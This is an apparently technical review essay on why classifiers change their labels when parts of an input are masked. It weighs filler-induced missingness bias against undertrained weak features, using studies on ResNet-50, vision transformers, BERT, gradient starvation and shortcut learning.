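Jain and colleagues removed patches step by step from 10,000 ImageNet test pictures. They blacked out the patches for ResNet-50 and dropped the corresponding tokens for ViT-S, a vision transformer of similar size. They removed patches in random order, most salient first, or least salient first. They used the same order for both networks and ranked salience with a ResNet-50's saliency maps.

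One of their pictures shows a flatworm. When some patches of the picture were blacked out, ResNet-50 labelled it "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on which patches were missing. ViT-S kept the label "flatworm" in two of the three cases and changed it to "sea slug" in the other.

The same thing happened across the test set. When half the patches were missing at random, ResNet-50's predictions were concentrated in a few classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". This is hard to explain by other evidence in the input, because the test pictures come from 1,000 classes and labels based on what remains visible should vary greatly too. The scattered black squares, however, appear in every picture and look rather like a crossword. A network with little evidence left might also fall back on some default class, but it would be an odd coincidence if that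 class happened to resemble the mask.

ResNet-50 also changed its predictions quickly when the least salient patches were blacked out first. In an additive classifier with a neutral filler, removing unimportant features should barely change the margin. Saliency is only a rough guide to importance, as Jain and colleagues acknowledge, and many small contributions can add up to a large one. Still, the early flips are much easier to explain if the black patches themselves contribute to the margin.

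To check whether the new labels were related to the pictures, they measured how close each new label was to the original one in WordNet, a database that arranges concepts in a hierarchy from general to specific. Once 25% of the image (49 patches) was masked, ResNet-50's new labels were largely unrelated to the original ones, while ViT-S's were still related.

The result holds for several networks and fill colours. Jain and colleagues found much the same bias with ResNet-18, VGG-16, InceptionV3 and a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial attacks. Filling the patches with the dataset's average colour, one random colour per image or a random colour for every pixel gave similar results to black. Blurring the patches reduced the bias but did not remove it. The bias was weaker with very large patches, which break a picture up less.

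In a further experiment, they trained networks to list every object in a photograph that belonged to one of 80 categories. These networks list every object whose logit is above a threshold, so losing one label does not automatically promote another. They then hid the people in 21,634 photographs, leaving visible any region that also belonged to another object. The ResNet-50's predictions about the other objects changed more often than the ViT-S's did. People provide context for some objects, such as baseball bats, so some of these changes may be reasonable, but both networks lost the same context.

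The bias also affects the methods researchers use to find salient features. LIME, for example, switches off random regions of a picture and fits a linear model to the changes in a class's logit. Jain and colleagues ran it on a ResNet-50 with eight filler colours and found that the top-ranked regions agreed across colours barely more than randomly chosen regions would. Hiding the top-ranked regions flipped the label about as fast as hiding random ones. On such a network, a flip after hiding a supposedly salient feature is weak evidence that the feature mattered, because hiding almost any part of the picture has the same effect.

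Finally, they retrained both networks on pictures with half the patches missing, an idea taken from remove-and-retrain, a procedure for testing explanations. The retrained ResNet-50 kept its labels for much longer than the standard one, while the ViT-S behaved much as before. This is what the view predicts, because a network that has seen thousands of pictures with black squares has learned that the squares are unrelated to the class. However, a network that often trains without half of each picture also has to learn to use whatever is left, so the improvement could come partly from better weights on the weaker features. That would support the third explanation as well.

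### The transformer's new labels

When ViT-S did change its prediction, the new label could not have come from filler, because there was none. The new labels were related classes, such as "sea slug" for a flatworm, which supports the view that other evidence in the input then determines the label. A flatworm with part of it removed still looks like a soft-bodied sea animal, so "sea slug" is a sensible label. The same study therefore supports one explanation for ResNet-50 and another for ViT-S.

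The main comparison, however, changes both the network and the way patches are removed. Jain and colleagues separated the two by also blacking out patches for ViT-S. ViT-S still showed much less bias than ResNet-50, and dropping the tokens instead reduced the bias further. Much of the difference must therefore come from the networks rather than from the absence of a filler. Balasubramanian and Feizi cite earlier studies in which vision transformers kept up to 60% accuracy on ImageNet with 80% of the image randomly blacked out.

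The same problem limits a more recent set of examples. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (Kang, Anzaku and colleagues, 2025) shows eight photographs that ResNet-50 labels correctly when they are intact but mislabels when they are partly masked. Its answer changes, for example, from "panda" to "soccer ball", from "corgi" to "doormat", from "tennis ball" to "mousetrap", from "hen" to "spotlight" and from "brambling" (a small bird) to "crossword puzzle". Vision transformers still label all eight correctly when the masked tokens are dropped.

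Kang and colleagues attribute these errors to missingness bias and use them to justify dropping tokens in their own method. But they also say that the network relies on "incomplete or misleading cues" once crucial details are gone, which is closer to the first view. The examples fit both accounts. "Crossword puzzle" looks like a response to the mask. The parrot may have been labelled a "quill" because its feathers were still visible, and the black and white of the "soccer ball" could come from the panda or from the black patches. The transformers' correct answers show that enough of each animal remained for some network to recognise it, but not that ResNet-50 would have done so without the black patches.

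### Lost content, filler colour and mask shape

Balasubramanian and Feizi give the view firmer support because they keep the network's weights fixed and change only the masking. Their method, layer masking, runs an ordinary convolutional network on only the visible part of a picture. At each layer, it discards the values in the hidden region and pads the border of the visible region with averages of the neighbouring visible values, so that there is no sharp edge there for the filters to respond to. It also passes the mask on to the next layer. Near the end, where the network averages over all positions, the method rescales the average to make up for the missing positions.

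The experiment measured ResNet-50's accuracy as a growing share of each picture was masked. The table gives the area under the accuracy curve, which is roughly the average accuracy over all masking levels. The irregular regions come from Quickshift, an algorithm that divides a picture along its visible boundaries.

| Regions removed | Order | Black filler | Grey filler | Layer masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
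| 16×16 patches | Random | 0.181 | 0.240 | 0.577 |
| 16×16 patches | Most salient first | 0.340 | 0.374 | 0.484 |
| 16×16 patches | Least salient first | 0.582 | 0.621 | 0.703 |
| Irregular regions | Random | 0.395 | 0.463 | 0.551 |
| Irregular regions | Most salient first | 0.124 | 0.137 | 0.159 |
| Irregular regions | Least salient first | 0.767 | 0.787 | 0.806 |

When random patches are hidden, the network is more than three times as accurate with layer masking as with black filler. Both methods hide the same content from the same network, so most of the accuracy lost with black filler was due to the filler itself.

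The first two rows show that with black and grey filler, removing random patches did more damage than removing the most salient ones. The reverse should happen if masking only takes information away. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) treats random removal as the baseline that a useful ranking should beat, and warns that a fixed filler value does not necessarily remove information. Balasubramanian and Feizi explain that scattered patches look like a maze or crossword, while the most salient patches tend to lie together and form a plainer shape. Layer masking restores the expected order, with 0.577 for random patches and 0.484 for the most salient.

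The view explains little of the accuracy loss in the fifth row. When the most salient irregular regions are removed first, accuracy is 0.124 with black filler and 0.159 with layer masking. Layer masking reduces the filler's influence, but almost all of the loss remains, so it must come mainly from the missing content. Many experiments that suppress a salient feature resemble this row more than the first one, because they hide one connected region, such as a face, instead of scattering small squares over the whole picture. The crossword results are therefore a poor guide to how often the mask causes flips in those experiments.

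A classifier can still use the colour and outline of a single connected mask as evidence. Balasubramanian and Feizi separate three effects of hiding an object: the loss of its content, the new colour in its place and the shape of the hole. To isolate the effect of shape, they cut the mask into quarters and move each to the opposite corner of the picture. The rearranged mask has the same area and colour, but its outline no longer matches the object's.

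One test compared ResNet-50's accuracy under the object-shaped mask and the broken mask, using pictures it had originally labelled correctly. Moving the mask's quarters usually uncovers parts of the object, so accuracy should rise with any masking method, and the useful comparison is how much it rises with each. A small rise suggests that the outline of the object-shaped mask was already helping the network identify the object. On average, layer masking had the lowest accuracy with object-shaped masks and the highest with broken ones, so the outline helped the network least under that method.

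For sunglasses and obelisks, the rise was much smaller with black or grey filler than with layer masking. A black patch shaped like sunglasses looks like sunglasses, and a grey patch shaped like an obelisk looks like an obelisk. In such cases the mask prevents a flip, and an experimenter who sees the label stay the same could wrongly conclude that the rest of the picture was enough to support that label.

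For a few other classes, the mask caused the error. ResNet-50 often labelled the prairie grouse, a brown bird, as "black grouse" under a black mask. The outline and surroundings may well have favoured some kind of grouse, but the black colour came from the mask. ResNet-50 also labelled the bee-eater, another bird, as a kite or a vulture. These flips could easily be mistaken for support for the first view, since the new label is closely related to the old one and seems to fit the scene. A related label is therefore good evidence of competing features only if the experimenter has removed the filler's influence, as Jain and colleagues did by dropping tokens.

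Training on masked pictures removes only part of the problem. Balasubramanian and Feizi repeated the test on a ResNet-50 trained on pictures that included grey filler. Its average accuracy under grey and black masks now matched or exceeded its accuracy under layer masking. For sunglasses and megaliths, however, the network still appeared to use the mask's outline. Training with random grey rectangles can teach a network to ignore grey filler without teaching it to ignore a hole shaped like a pair of sunglasses.

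### Replacement words in text

An experimenter can delete a word from a text without putting anything in its place, but the method of removal still matters. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) compares several methods for classifiers built on the language models BERT and RoBERTa: cutting the word out and closing the gap, setting its vector to zero, replacing it with a mask token (a marker that stands for a hidden word), or stopping the attention layers from reading it. On film reviews, BERT was up to 10.45 percentage points less accurate with zeroed vectors than with the mask token. That may be because BERT was originally trained partly to predict the words behind mask tokens, whereas its training included no zero vectors.

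Deleting words also made RoBERTa less accurate on the film reviews, by up to 4.72 points compared with blocking attention to them. Deletion moves all the later words to new positions and can leave an ungrammatical sentence. A flip after a deletion is easier to attribute to the missing evidence than a flip after a grey square, but the removal itself can still contribute to it.

A language model can fill the gap with a plausible word, which looks more natural. In input marginalisation, BERT supplies many candidate words, the classifier scores the text with each one, and the experimenter averages the scores, giving more weight to likelier words. Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) found in *Double Trouble* that the likeliest word is often the one just removed. BERT predicted the missing word correctly about 49% of the time in film reviews, 60% in pairs of sentences and 65% in longer passages with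 questions.

When "stepping" is hidden in the phrase "a good stepping stone", BERT gives it a probability of 0.979. The original word then makes up 97.9% of the average, so the classifier's output can change by at most 2.1 percentage points, however strongly it depends on that word. Pham and colleagues replaced the weights of a classifier's last layer with random values three times, and the method's importance scores for such predictable words stayed near zero each time. The scores reflected how predictable the words were to BERT and had almost nothing to do with the classifier.

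Replacing a hidden word with a language model's prediction can cause errors in both directions. If the model restores the original word, the label stays the same and the word seems unimportant. If the model supplies a different word, that word is new evidence. Suppose an experimenter hides the last word of the invented review "The acting was superb" and the model fills in "terrible". The label flips to "negative", though nothing in the original review supported that label. Realistic filling can also restore hidden evidence in images. Balasubramanian and Feizi note that a generative model may paint a dog's hidden snout back in.

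The choice of filler can also affect which explanation method appears to work best. One common test removes the words that a method ranks highest and measures how far the classifier's confidence falls. When Pham and colleagues ran this test on film reviews by deleting words, a method that ranks words by deleting them scored 0.424, against 0.473 for input marginalisation (lower is better). When they used BERT to replace the words instead, input marginalisation scored better, at 0.492 against 0.507. Each method scored better when the test removed words in the same way as the method itself.

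They also measured how much accuracy the classifiers lost.

| Change to the text | Film reviews | Sentence pairs | Passages with questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word deleted | 3.52 points | 4.92 points | 1.10 points |
| One word replaced by BERT | 2.20 points | 4.86 points | 0.24 points |
| About half the words deleted | 16.38 points | 25.74 points | 17.85 points |

Deleting a single word does little harm, so the gap itself can have little effect. Flips after one deletion therefore probably come from the missing word and the words that remain. Deleting half the words does far more damage, but the table does not separate the effect of lost content from that of broken sentences.

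### Correcting the bias after training

Recent work tries to remove the filler's effect without retraining the network or changing how it processes an input. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, begin with a vision transformer that correctly labelled a brain scan "tumor". When they blacked out patches that did not matter to the diagnosis, the label changed to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. So a transformer can also be vulnerable to the filler if patches are blacked out instead of having their tokens dropped.

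They measure the bias by comparing how often the classifier chooses each class on masked inputs and on whole ones. If q is the share of whole inputs in a class and p is the share of masked inputs, the bias is

D = Σ p ln(p/q), summed over all classes.

D is zero when the classifier gives each label to the same share of whole and masked scans. If it labels half of the whole scans "tumor" but only 10% of the masked ones, D is about 0.37. D compares totals, so it can miss individual flips. If equal numbers of scans moved from "tumor" to "healthy" and from "healthy" to "tumor", D would still be zero.

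Their correction, MCal, adjusts the classifier's logits without changing the classifier. It multiplies the logit vector by a matrix and adds a constant for each class. They train the matrix and constants on pairs of whole and masked inputs to recover the whole input's label from the masked input's logits. A separate correction for each masking level works better than a single one, because the bias depends on how much of the input is missing.

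This simple correction may work because r in the margin formula can be nearly constant. If black patches add about 2 to the logit for "healthy" in every scan, for example, subtracting 2 cancels r. Sridhar and colleagues tested the correction on medical images, medical exam questions and tables of patient data. It often reduced the bias more than either retraining or changing a vision transformer to ignore the hidden patches. They conclude that the bias is often superficial, meaning the network's output still contains enough information to recover the original label.

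This conclusion goes further than the tests allow, because a correction that restores the original label does not by itself show that the filler caused the flip. Random masks sometimes hide the tumour itself, and "healthy" is then a reasonable label for what remains. D still counts that change as bias, and the correction is trained to undo it. Sridhar and colleagues partly answer this objection by showing that the shift towards "healthy" persists when they leave the central patches, where tumours are most likely to be, unmasked.

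MCal would also work poorly with a mask that resembles a particular class. It receives only the logits, and a prairie grouse under a black mask may produce much the same logits as a partly hidden black grouse. Any adjustment that corrects the first would then mislabel the second. Having many classes is also a problem, since a full correction for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet would have 1,001,000 parameters. Sridhar and colleagues warn of overfitting in such cases and suggest a simpler matrix, but their tests did not include ImageNet.

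## The view that the weaker features were learned badly

When a square hides a Pomeranian's face, the photograph still shows its fur, legs and tail. On this view, those features would be enough to identify the dog, but the classifier gives them too little weight because it could already predict the label from the face during training. With the face hidden, a slight preference for another class can decide the label.

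If this view is correct, a classifier trained without the strong feature should be able to get the right answer from what is left.

### Why learning slows down once a strong feature fits the labels

The effect appears even in logistic regression, a classifier that adds up weighted features. Let y be +1 for class A and −1 for class B. For a training example with feature values xᵢ, weights wᵢ and a default b, the margin in favour of the correct class is

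z = y(b + Σ wᵢxᵢ)

and the probability of the correct class is p = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). Training lowers the loss −ln p by gradient descent, which repeatedly moves each weight a small step in the direction that reduces the loss. The loss changes with z at the rate −(1 − p), and z changes with wᵢ at the rate yxᵢ. Each step therefore changes the weight by

Δwᵢ = η(1 − p)yxᵢ

where η is a small constant. The factor 1 − p is the same for every feature. It is 0.5 when the classifier is guessing and 0.01 when the correct class has a probability of 99%. A strong feature that produces this confidence thus slows the learning of every other feature in the example fiftyfold.

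In an invented example, a strong feature is 3 for class A and −3 for class B, while a weak feature is 1 for class A and −1 for class B. Either feature alone identifies the class perfectly. If the weights start at zero, each training step changes the strong feature's weight three times as much as the weak feature's. Since a feature's contribution is its weight times its value, the strong feature contributes nine times as much to the margin. The table gives the contributions for a class A input once training has raised the probability of class A to 99%, with the default held fixed.

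| Features in training | Default | Strong | Weak | Margin | Label without the strong feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0 | 4.14 | 0.46 | 4.60 | A, 61% |
| Both | −1 | 5.04 | 0.56 | 4.60 | B, 61% |
| Weak only | −1 | – | 5.60 | 4.60 | A, 99% |

In the first row, the small weight on the weak feature is just enough to keep the label. In the second, a modest default towards B outweighs the weak feature. The third row shows that the weak feature could have supported the label alone, though learning it that well takes about ten times as many steps. Training longer on both features helps very little. The two weights keep growing in the same proportion, and the weak feature's contribution would pass 1 only after roughly 80 times as much training.

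Unequal class frequencies can produce defaults of this size. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) shows that, in a simplified model, logistic regression learns a default equal to the logarithm of the ratio between the class frequencies. If 73% of the training examples belong to B, the default is about 1 towards B.

### The ditch beside the road

Sutton, Sindelar and McCallum (2006), in *Reducing Weight Undertraining in Structured Discriminative Learning*, call this problem "weight undertraining". They take an example from Dean Pomerleau, who trained neural networks to steer a vehicle. On a dirt road, one network drove well in one direction but swerved from side to side in the other. It had relied mostly on a ditch, which was always on the right during training but on the left when the vehicle drove the other way. The network could detect the edges of the road but had not learned how to use them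 to steer. However, the ditch had moved rather than disappeared, so it also gave the network false evidence.

Sutton and colleagues removed the strong feature completely in an experiment on artificial data. They generated ten random variables whose sum determined the probability of each class. The strong feature was an eleventh variable, equal to that sum multiplied by a constant α, plus a little noise. They trained a logistic regression on 1,000 examples and tested it with and without the eleventh variable, repeating this on 100 datasets for each value of α. When α was small, removing the variable made no difference. When α was large, accuracy fell sharply, even though the ten weak variables contained the same information.

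Regularisation, which penalises large weights, probably contributed to this. If the penalty is the sum of the squared weights, giving each weak variable its correct weight of 1 results in a penalty of 10. With α = 10, a weight of 0.1 on the strong variable produces almost the same predictions with a penalty of only 0.01. The filler cannot have caused the loss of accuracy, because removing a variable from a linear model is the same as setting it to zero, which was also this variable's average.

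Sutton and colleagues' remedy, feature bagging, trains separate models on different groups of features and combines them. They tested it on conditional random fields, which label the words of a sentence while taking neighbouring labels into account. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 85.45 to 86.61 for finding names and from 94.34 to 94.77 for finding noun phrases.

The combined model is equivalent to a single conditional random field whose weights are averages of the separate models' weights. Ordinary training could have produced those weights but did not, so the problem was the training, not what the model could represent. But these tests used ordinary text with all its features present, so they do not show how many labels would stay the same if the strongest evidence were hidden.

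### Training against an adversary who deletes features

Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, train a classifier on the assumption that an adversary will delete the K most useful features from each example. They choose the weights w that minimise

½‖w‖² + C Σₙ max [1 − yₙ Σⱼ wⱼxₙⱼ(1 − aₙⱼ)]₊

Here aₙⱼ is 1 if the adversary deletes feature j from example n and 0 otherwise, and the maximum is over all ways of deleting K features. The brackets [ ]₊ turn negative values into zero, so an example adds no loss once its margin reaches 1. The constant C sets how much errors count compared with large weights.

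The adversary does the most damage by deleting the K features that contribute most to the margin. In the first row of the table above, deleting one feature leaves a margin of 0.46, so the loss under this objective would still be 0.54 and training would continue. With a large C, training ends when both features contribute exactly 1. The weak feature then has a weight of 1 and the strong feature a weight of 1/3.

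Globerson and Roweis compared their method with a support vector machine, a standard linear classifier trained without the adversary. They trained both on pairs of handwritten digits, using 50 images of each digit, then deleted up to 150 of the 784 pixels at random from the test images. As they deleted more pixels, their method's error rate rose more slowly than the support vector machine's. When they deleted 50 pixels from images of 4 and 7, training against an adversary that deleted only 25 worked best, because random deletions do less damage than an adversary's.

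Deleting a pixel in these images set it to zero, the same value as the blank background. After the adversary deleted 50 pixels, a nine looked like a seven and an eight looked like a five. Label flips caused by such deletions would also fit the view that the filler itself acts as evidence.

In their spam-filtering test on 5,000 emails from one author's mailbox, 40% of them spam, the new method did better than the support vector machine with up to 20 of the 185 terms deleted. Beyond that, too little evidence was left, and both methods' error rates approached 40%. A filter that labelled every email legitimate would have that error rate, so both methods had apparently defaulted to the more common class.

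Alavi observed a similar fallback in a deep network that classified photographs of birds. Alavi randomised the background and a watermark during training so that neither could help, and in some training pictures replaced the bird with one of the other class but kept the old label. When at least a fifth of the pictures were mislabelled in this way, the network predicted the more common class. The rarer class made up 21% of the data, which corresponds to default log-odds of about 1.3 against it.

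### Gradient starvation

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for a related effect in a simplified network. If every example of a class contains one feature and only some contain a second, the network learns the second feature more slowly because the first already accounts for the labels.

Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, give a more general definition. Let sᵢ be the strength of feature i in the training data and zⱼ* the network's response to feature j at the end of training. Feature i starves feature j if

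dzⱼ*/d(sᵢ²) < 0

which means that making feature i stronger leaves the network with a weaker response to feature j. They prove that this happens for two features of unequal strength whose learning is coupled. The proof covers two-class problems and treats the network as a linear function of its parameters, which is accurate for extremely wide networks. The invented example above behaves in a similar way. If the strong feature's value were 5 instead of 3, the weak feature would contribute 0.18 to the margin at 99% confidence instead of 0.46.

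The effect appeared in a real network with 500 hidden units, trained to separate two curved groups of points. When the groups overlapped horizontally, the network used both coordinates and drew a curved boundary. When a slight shift opened a narrow gap between the groups, the network relied on the horizontal coordinate and ignored the vertical one. Neither longer training nor a different architecture changed this.

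A test on coloured digits is closer to the claim about suppressed features. The network had to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9. Colour agreed with the label in 80% or 90% of the training images, but in only 10% of the test images. Random label errors limited accuracy from shape alone to 75%. An ordinary network scored 23.7% on the test images, while one trained on greyscale images scored 73.0%. The shapes were therefore easy enough to learn, but colour had kept the ordinary network from relying on them sufficiently.

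Pezeshki and colleagues propose spectral decoupling, which replaces the usual penalty on large weights with a penalty on large logits. This stops the network from becoming so confident that the training examples no longer affect it. On the coloured digits, it raised test accuracy to 68.4%. Like the ordinary network, the new one scored only 9.4% when shown misleading colours without digits, so it had still learned the colours. But it was less confident about them, so the shapes could outweigh them. They tuned the method using the test images, so the size of the gain is less certain than its direction.

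Starvation is usually partial. In *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?*, Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022) trained language models on questions that could be answered using any of three shortcuts. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but fails elsewhere. The models preferred to look for the answer in the first sentence, but they had learned a mixture of shortcuts, since they also did better when only one of the other two worked than when none did.

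The features a model relies on most can also change during training. On multiple-choice questions, the models first favoured answers that shared words with the passage, then came to rely more on individual words that often appeared in correct answers. A feature that takes longer to learn can therefore become more influential than an earlier one, at least when the later feature is a better or simpler guide to the training labels.

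### Whac-A-Mole

If strong features hold back the learning of weaker ones, making a strong feature less useful in training should make a network rely more on others, which may also be shortcuts. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) built the UrbanCars dataset to study this in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*. Each picture shows a car in the centre, a scene behind it and another object to its right. The network must distinguish urban cars, such as sedans, from country vehicles, such as trucks. The background and the object each match the type of car in 95% of the training pictures, independently of each other, so both are misleading in only 0.25%.

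Li and colleagues measured reliance on the background by how far accuracy fell when only the background was misleading (the background gap), and measured reliance on the object the same way (the object gap). They report that many methods for reducing reliance on one shortcut increased reliance on another. Alavi later ran the same benchmark with Just Train Twice, which trains a second model with extra weight on the first model's mistakes. The method closed the background gap but widened the object gap to 16.4 percentage points.

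Li and colleagues also found a shortcut in ImageNet, where many training photographs of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters. When they added a similar watermark to every test photograph, ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points. A ResNet-50 trained on pictures with altered textures, to reduce its reliance on texture, gained 52 points on cartons, which suggests that it relied more on the watermark. But the watermark raised this model's average probability for "carton" by less, and its accuracy over all classes fell by only 17.3 points. The two falls are hard to compare because this model started from a lower accuracy of 60.1%, so the evidence that reliance grew is mixed.

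A gap can widen without another feature gaining weight. In Alavi's additive model, removing the network's reliance on one shortcut leaves the balance between its other features unchanged. Suppose the car contributes 2 to the margin, the background 1.5 and the object 3. If only the object is misleading, the margin is 2 + 1.5 − 3 = 0.5 and the label is right. Once training has removed the background's influence, the margin is 2 − 3 = −1 and the label is wrong. The object's contribution is the same as before, but the background no longer helps to offset it. In general, a correctly classified input becomes an error if its margin was no greater than the contribution of the shortcut that training removed.

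Alavi found the predicted pattern in bird photographs with two shortcuts, the background and a watermark. After training removed the background's influence, accuracy on pictures with a misleading watermark fell from 97.3% to 93.5%, but accuracy on the hardest combination of shortcuts rose from 66.5% to 93.4%. In an experiment with eight artificial shortcuts in pictures of cats and dogs, removing the influence of four lowered accuracy by 42.4 percentage points on pictures where only the other four were misleading. Alavi discloses that AI tools drafted the proofs and helped design and run the experiments, so independent replication would be particularly useful.

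The Whac-A-Mole results describe changes between one trained network and another. When an experimenter hides part of a single input, the weights stay fixed, so the network cannot learn to rely more on something else. The results can show how training divides weight between features, but they do not measure how often hiding a feature flips a label. To connect the two, researchers would have to hide the same feature in the same inputs before and after retraining.

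How shortcuts interact is still unclear. *MiMu* (2025), which proposes a way to reduce shortcut learning in transformers, suggests that a weak shortcut may make a model rely less on a strong one. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) notes that tests for known shortcuts can miss new reliance on unknown ones.

### Poor weights or missing features

A deep network that fails to use a weak feature may detect it but give it too little weight in the last layer, or may never have learned to detect it. Alavi's experiments include both cases. For the birds, Alavi started from a network already trained on ImageNet. Retraining only its last layer on edited pictures raised accuracy on the hardest combination from 66.5% to 95.7%, close to the 98.2% from retraining the whole network. The network had therefore detected the birds well enough but weighted them badly.

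Alavi trained another network from scratch on pictures of cats and dogs with four shortcuts. It scored 99.2% on ordinary test pictures and 0% when all the shortcuts were misleading. Retraining the last layer raised accuracy on the misleading pictures to only 19.0%, compared with 71.3% for retraining the whole network. The original network had never learned much of the information needed to recognise the animals. If such a network mislabels a picture after its strongest evidence is suppressed, adjusting the last layer will not reliably restore the correct label.

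### Remedies and what they cost

The most direct remedy is to delete the strong feature from some training examples. In the first row of the worked table, an example with both features changes the weights very little, because 1 − p is only 0.01. Without the strong feature, the same example has a probability of 61%, so 1 − p rises to 0.39 and the weak feature's weight changes 39 times as fast.

Dropout applies a similar idea inside a network by switching off randomly chosen units during training. It did not help in the experiment with the two curved groups of points, possibly because many hidden units encoded the horizontal coordinate, so switching some off did not hide it. Cutout hides a random square of each training picture. The table compares ordinary training with three remedies.

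| Remedy | Ordinary test | Harder test |
|---|---|---|
| Feature bagging, finding names | F1 from 85.45 to 86.61 | – |
| Cutout, ImageNet | 76.1% to 77.0% | Watermark added: 49.4% to 59.0% |
| Spectral decoupling, hair colour in portraits | 94.61% to 91.64% | Worst group: 40.35% to 83.24% |

Bagging and Cutout did not reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs in these tests. Spectral decoupling reduced it by about three points on the portraits, where the classifier had used gender to guess hair colour and did worst on blond men, who made up only 0.85% of the training data.

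Accuracy can fall much further when a remedy teaches a network to ignore a feature. In Alavi's four-shortcut test, accuracy was only about 73% using the animals alone, compared with 99.2% for the network that used the shortcuts. But a classifier doesn't have to ignore the strong feature in complete inputs to keep its label when that feature is suppressed. It only has to learn the weaker features well enough to classify without the strong one, which is the aim of feature bagging and deletion during training.

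Training against deletion requires choosing K, the number of features to delete. Globerson and Roweis chose it using a separate set of examples with the same amount of deletion as the test set. A developer who does not know how much of an input will be missing cannot choose K this way. If K is too small, the weak features may still be undertrained. If it is too large, the features left after deletion no longer identify the class.

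## How to tell which explanation fits a given flip

The label changes only if the remaining evidence for it is weak, and often it isn't. With enough redundant evidence, the label stays the same despite evidence for another class, an unlucky choice of filler for the hidden parts, or poorly weighted features. It therefore helps to know how much of an input can be hidden before its label changes.

### How much a picture can lose

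Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. A ResNet-50 trained on intact photographs correctly labelled 76.68% of intact photographs but only 0.5% of damaged ones. Networks of the same design trained from scratch on damaged photographs correctly labelled 63.53% of damaged ones. The remaining 10% of pixels were therefore enough to identify most of the objects, and lost information can explain at most about 13 of the 76 percentage points that the first network lost.

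The other 63 points come from the filler, from weights that did not suit the remaining pixels, or from both. The new networks had learned both to ignore average-coloured pixels and to recognise objects from scattered dots, so their accuracy does not separate the two effects.

Hooker and colleagues devised this procedure, remove-and-retrain, to check saliency methods. They ranked the pixels of every training and test picture by a method's estimate of their importance, replaced the top share and trained five new networks. If the top-ranked pixels matter, replacing them should lower accuracy more than replacing random ones. The table shows ImageNet accuracy after retraining. VarGrad, one of the methods, adds noise to a picture 15 times and ranks pixels by how much their gradients vary.

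| Pixels replaced | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 72.65% | 69.13% | 63.53% |
| Ranked highest by plain gradients | 72.94% | 70.97% | 66.75% |
| Ranked highest by VarGrad | 69.24% | 39.23% | 10.41% |

VarGrad tended to remove whole objects, after which even networks trained for the task classified few images correctly. Random removal leaves some pixels from every part of the object, so the 63.53% accuracy under random removal is a poor guide to what happens when a square hides a face.

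Replacing the pixels with the largest gradients did less harm than replacing random ones. Hooker and colleagues conclude that plain gradients are no better than chance at finding the pixels that matter. Alternatively, the replaced pixels may have traced the object's outline, which the retrained networks learned to recognise, much as ResNet-50 recognised sunglasses from the shape of a mask. In either case, a label may survive the removal of supposedly important pixels because the experimenter removed the wrong ones.

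### How little a classifier needs

Carter, Jain and colleagues, in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, looked for the smallest set of pixels that keeps a network confident in its label. They call a set S sufficient if the predicted class c still has at least a chosen probability τ when everything else is masked:

f_c(x_S) ≥ τ

They found such sets by starting from the whole picture and repeatedly masking the pixel whose loss lowered the network's confidence least. They did this for pictures in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, until only 5% of each picture's pixels remained. The table gives the results for ResNet20, a 20-layer convolutional network.

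| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Whole pictures | Whole pictures | 92.52% |
| Whole pictures | Selected 5% of pixels | 92.48% |
| Whole pictures | Random 5% of pixels | 9.98% |
| Selected 5% | Selected 5% | 92.49% |
| Random 5% | Random 5% | 50.25% |

Four people classified pictures reduced to the selected 5% of the pixels and were right only 19.2% of the time. Carter and colleagues use the term overinterpretation for cases where a network finds strong evidence for a class in pixels that look meaningless to a person.

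The sets of pixels also differ between networks. One ResNet18 classified images with 94.8% accuracy from its own selected pixels, but a second ResNet18, trained on the same data from different starting weights, was only 25.8% accurate on those pixels. An image can therefore contain many small groups of pixels, each enough for some network to classify it. Hiding the part a person would call salient may not remove the evidence a given network uses.

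The same happens with larger photographs. Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, needed on average only about 9% of a picture to be at least 90% confident. For a pizza, those pixels lay mostly on the edge of the plate and the table, and for a traffic light they lay in the sky.

These sets are weaker evidence than they seem. The search ran with the filler already in place, so it could have found pixels that support the prediction only in combination with the filler. Retraining partly addresses this, because a new network learned the task from the selected pixels. But the first network's prediction determined which pixels were kept, so their positions may reveal the label even where their colours do not.

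### Hiding birds in four ways

In *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, Agarwal and Nguyen (2019) used a segmentation network to outline the bird in each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They hid each bird in four ways, using a different filler each time, and ran Inception-v3 on the resulting images.

| Filling | Pictures still labelled correctly |
|---|---|
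| None (original picture) | 92.3% |
| Blurred bird | 26.4% |
| Grey | 13.3% |
| Inpainted background | 8.9% |
| Random noise | 4.4% |

Hiding the bird flipped the label in most pictures, whether the bird was blurred, filled with grey or inpainted. The network still predicted the right kind of bird in more than a quarter of the blurred pictures, probably because blurring preserves the bird's colours and rough shape, while grey preserves only the outline. With inpainting, most of the correct predictions presumably came from the background, although the inpainting network may sometimes have added something birdlike.

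Agarwal and Nguyen treat the low accuracy after inpainting as a sign that inpainting removes the bird's features effectively. By that measure, noise would be the best filler, but noise leaves the outline visible and adds a pattern that ordinary photographs lack. Low accuracy can mean that the filler removed the old evidence or that it added evidence for another class.

A classifier can also keep its label when the whole picture is blurred. In a test on 2,000 completely blurred ImageNet photographs, the network still gave the original class an average probability of 0.32. A label that survives blurring is therefore weak evidence of redundancy, because the network may still be using the blurred salient feature.

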